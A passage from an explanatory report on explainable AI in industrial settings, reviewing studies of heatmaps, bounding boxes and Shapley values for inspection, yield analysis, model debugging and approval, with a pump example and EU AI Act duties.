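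| Use | Question about P101 | Does the explanation have to be faithful to the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an alarm | Which part should the technician inspect? | No, a correct statement about the pump is enough |
| Finding a root cause | Why do its bearings keep wearing out? | No, but the stated cause must be the real one |
| Debugging the model | Why did the network miss last winter's fault? | Yes |
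| Approving the model | Will it still work next winter? | Yes, if the approval relies on the explanation |

For the first use, the statement about the pump needs evidence that doesn't come from the network. For example, impacts at 90 hertz in an envelope spectrum are evidence of a worn outer race, whatever the network computed. But if the screen displays "worn outer race" whenever the network outputs "bearing fault", that message repeats the network's mistakes and adds no evidence.

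### Inspecting products with a heatmap

The best industrial experiment on how workers act on a prediction took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, and is reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Each of 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. With each image, they saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers randomly assigned to one of the two conditions also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be.

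| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap improved the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. The heatmap did not slow the workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per image. The study came closer to working conditions than most studies of explanations, because the workers had 13.8 years of work experience on average and the task was a copy of their real job.

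The last column shows that workers who had only the score did worse than the algorithm alone, largely because they overruled it when it was right. With the heatmap, the average worker did about as well as the algorithm, and 73% of the workers in that group did better. The figures for overruling wrong predictions are based on very few boards, since the algorithm's reported rates imply that it misjudged only about five of the 200 (two missed defects and three false alarms).

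The experiment also can't show that the heatmap's faithfulness to the model mattered. Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, since the score is the same. But it shows the worker where to look, and a second program that located defects independently of the score might have helped just as much. The heatmaps did not use an ontology, and workers could check a missing component against the reference image without understanding the algorithm.

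That kind of checking may be why the result was so good. Müller's review found that saliency maps often had no effect on people's performance or made it worse, and that the choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference. Müller also cites an earlier review by Fok and Weld, who suggested that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the prediction. A worn race inside a closed housing is much harder to verify than a missing component on a circuit board. An explanation for P101 would therefore be more useful if it included something the engineer can measure from outside, such as the 90 hertz peak.

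### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept its output even though their own judgment or further checks would have served them better. An explanation can encourage this by leading them to check whether the reason sounds right, which is easier than the original task, and to stop looking for other evidence.

On P101, the network that relied on oil temperature could output "bearing fault" for a healthy pump in a heatwave. An engineer who saw only "bearing fault, 0.60" might check the vibration before ordering a part. If the screen also displayed "worn outer race on B2", a common way for bearings to fail, the engineer might order the part straight away.

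In a similar second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the correct predictions instead of 72.4%, but they also followed 49.2% of the wrong ones instead of 42.3%. Heatmaps had helped the factory workers tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they made the radiologists agree with the algorithm more often in general, which improved accuracy because the algorithm was usually right.

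Explanations can also mislead people when the prediction is correct. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated an inspection job at a chocolate factory. Participants saw a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of them was faulty. They always knew whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the AI-assisted trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers set both the classifications and the boxes by hand, so they could control the errors. These are the shares of wrong decisions in two experiments with 30 people each:

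| Situation | Experiment 1, no box | Experiment 1, with box | Experiment 2, no box | Experiment 2, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Correct alarm, box on an intact bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, no alarm | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. People could see that a boxed bar was intact, so the boxes did not make false alarms more convincing. The harm occurred in the second row, where the AI correctly reported a fault but the box was in the wrong place. Many participants looked at the intact bar and declared the whole mould fine. In the harder second experiment, this happened more than half the time. Eye tracking in the first experiment showed that people searched the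 rest of the mould for 0.7 seconds with a misplaced box and 1.2 seconds without one.

Across all trials, boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, because nearly half the trials had a correct box and only a tenth had a misplaced one. These averages therefore obscure the problem with misplaced boxes. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and trained inspectors might search more thoroughly.

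Müller and colleagues treat misplaced boxes as wrong explanations of correct decisions, but people were misled because the box was wrong about where the chocolate was faulty. If a real network had recognised faulty moulds by a reflection on an intact bar, a perfectly faithful box would have marked the reflection, and people would probably have made the same mistake. The equivalent on P101 would be a correct "bearing fault" alarm with a sentence that names B2 as the damaged bearing when the damage is in another of the four. A technician would open B2's housing, find nothing, report a false alarm and leave the damaged bearing running.

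Plants can check for over-reliance if they record what people think before they see the AI's answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who monitor drones for cyberattacks, does this with two measures:

- relative positive AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right;
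- relative positive self-reliance, the share of cases in which a person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose an engineer diagnoses 100 alarms. In 20 of them, the engineer's first answer is wrong and the network's is right, and the engineer switches in 15, so the first measure is 0.75. In another ten, the engineer's first answer is right and the network's is wrong, and the engineer keeps that answer in six, so the second measure is 0.60. If a new explanation raised the first measure to 0.95 but lowered the second to 0.20, the engineer would defer to the network more often without judging it any better. The engineer would still give 21 correct final answers in these 30 cases (19 + 2 instead of 15 + 6), so the change could not be detected from accuracy alone.

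### Finding the cause of lost yield

The strongest evidence of an economic benefit comes from a semiconductor plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, then owned by Hitachi ABB. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) wanted to know which of the 200 production steps for a transistor chip were responsible for lost yield, meaning chips that failed the final test. Using data on 1,197 production batches with 3,614 parameters each, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees, not a deep network, to predict the yield. They then computed Shapley values and combined them for each production step.

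This is a small version of adding up scores over parts in a knowledge graph. The study used no ontology, and a plain list that assigned each parameter to exactly one step was enough.

An implantation step and an etching step came out on top. The process engineers said that the parameters in these steps could not be adjusted directly but might depend on which machine did the work. The model then estimated which machine was associated with the best yield at each step. To test the suggestion, Hitachi ABB produced a batch of 24 wafers in four groups of six and kept all other steps the same:

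| Machines | Yield, rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|
| Worst-rated at both steps | 38.2 |
| Better machine for implantation only | 50.6 |
| Better machine for etching only | 85.7 |
| Better machines at both steps | 86.0 |

Nearly all the gain came from the etching step, although implantation had a higher score. Senoner and colleagues explain that the scores also reflected how often the plant had used the bad machines. An engineer who could change only one step and chose the one with the higher score would have made the less effective change for this batch.

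The experiment compared the worst machines with the best, so the gain in ordinary production is smaller. Yield loss fell by 21.7% compared with the plant's historical average. The company then applied the method to another chip, and yield loss fell by 51.3%. That figure compares February to June 2020 with July and August, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the company confirmed that its usual methods of correlation analysis and expert knowledge had not identified the two steps involved.

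The engineers used the scores to find the right machines, then worked out for themselves what was wrong there. The implantation machines were prone to particles that made chips fail, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers. Senoner and colleagues warn that their method picks up correlations and that only an experiment can confirm an improvement. The method also can't find a cause that never varied. If an oven had always run too hot, the data would include no batches made at a lower temperature for comparison.

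Faithfulness to one particular model mattered little here. When the researchers replaced the boosted trees with a random forest, the two rankings of the steps had a correlation of 0.93 and led to the same choice of machines. The researchers used the model to learn about the plant, and a misleading score would have led to a wasted experiment. A plant that acted on the scores without such an experiment would have no protection against errors in the model or the explanation.

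None of these studies of boards, X-rays, chocolate or wafers tested explanations expressed in ontology terms. Confalonieri and colleagues measured how well users performed with ontology-guided decision trees, but the tasks did not involve machines. Bayer and colleagues collected only ratings.

### Debugging a model

A correct statement about a machine can mislead engineers about what a network has learned. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* used Grad-CAM and altered input signals to examine networks that diagnosed bearing faults from spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a vibration change over time. Removing the timing information hardly affected the networks' performance, as they had learned average frequency profiles instead. The study concludes that these profiles reflect the physical properties of the particular test rig, such as how it transmits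 vibration, more than general signs of bearing damage.

A developer needs to know this before moving the network to another machine. Explaining each correct diagnosis with "the outer race is worn" would have hidden it. The most informative step was removing the timing and running the networks again, which tested what they compute.

Müller's review supports treating debugging separately. Saliency maps helped more often in tasks that focused on the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, than in tasks that focused on the image. In tasks about the AI, the maps helped mostly when its prediction was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped mostly when it was right. The same map can therefore be useful to a developer looking for errors and risky for an inspector who has to decide about a product.

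### Approving a model for use

Someone who approves a network has to judge how it will behave on new recordings. If they approve P101's network because they believe it responds to bearing wear, an unfaithful explanation could hide the network's reliance on oil temperature until cold weather causes errors. Tests under all relevant conditions could replace the explanation, but plants rarely have the data for them.

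The experts Siemens interviewed disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some favoured black-box tests, which check only inputs and outputs, and one said certifiers did not need to understand the AI. Others thought explanations could help authorities understand a model or strengthen a safety argument. According to the white paper, authorities generally don't accept statistical measures such as accuracy as proof of safety, and some companies have stopped planned market launches as a result.

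People who assess a model may also judge it by the wrong standard. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) simulated safety audits in three experiments. Participants saw pictures of people near railway tracks, with everyone the AI had supposedly detected highlighted in red, and rated how well the AI had done its job. An instruction video had told them that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, but where people stood in relation to the tracks influenced the ratings most.

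The participants were not professional auditors, and the 33 people in the first experiment came from a university's volunteer pool. Their concern was reasonable, since missing a person on the tracks is worse than missing one on a platform, but their ratings confused how well the component does its task with how safe the whole train would be. A plant could avoid this confusion on P101 by writing down before the audit what the network has to detect, under which conditions, and how many misses are acceptable.

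### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The 2021 proposal, which the Siemens white paper quotes, worded this transparency requirement in nearly the same way. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method or require an ontology.

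In industry, the high-risk category mainly covers AI used as a safety component, for example in certain machinery or in the supply of water, gas or electricity. A network that shuts down a dangerous machine to protect workers could fall within it, but one that only advises a maintenance engineer about P101 normally would not. Mević and Krivić also mention a legal right to explanation, but that right applies to people subject to automated decisions, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know why a pump triggered an alarm.

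The EU AI Act originally applied its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the amended text before planning around either timetable.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and places its main duties on manufacturers. It covers some machines that operate with a degree of autonomy and whose behaviour evolves by itself. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions, and the reasons for them, to operators in an understandable way. This would apply to a robot that changes its own path but not to a diagnosis on P101's screen, which is not a planned action.
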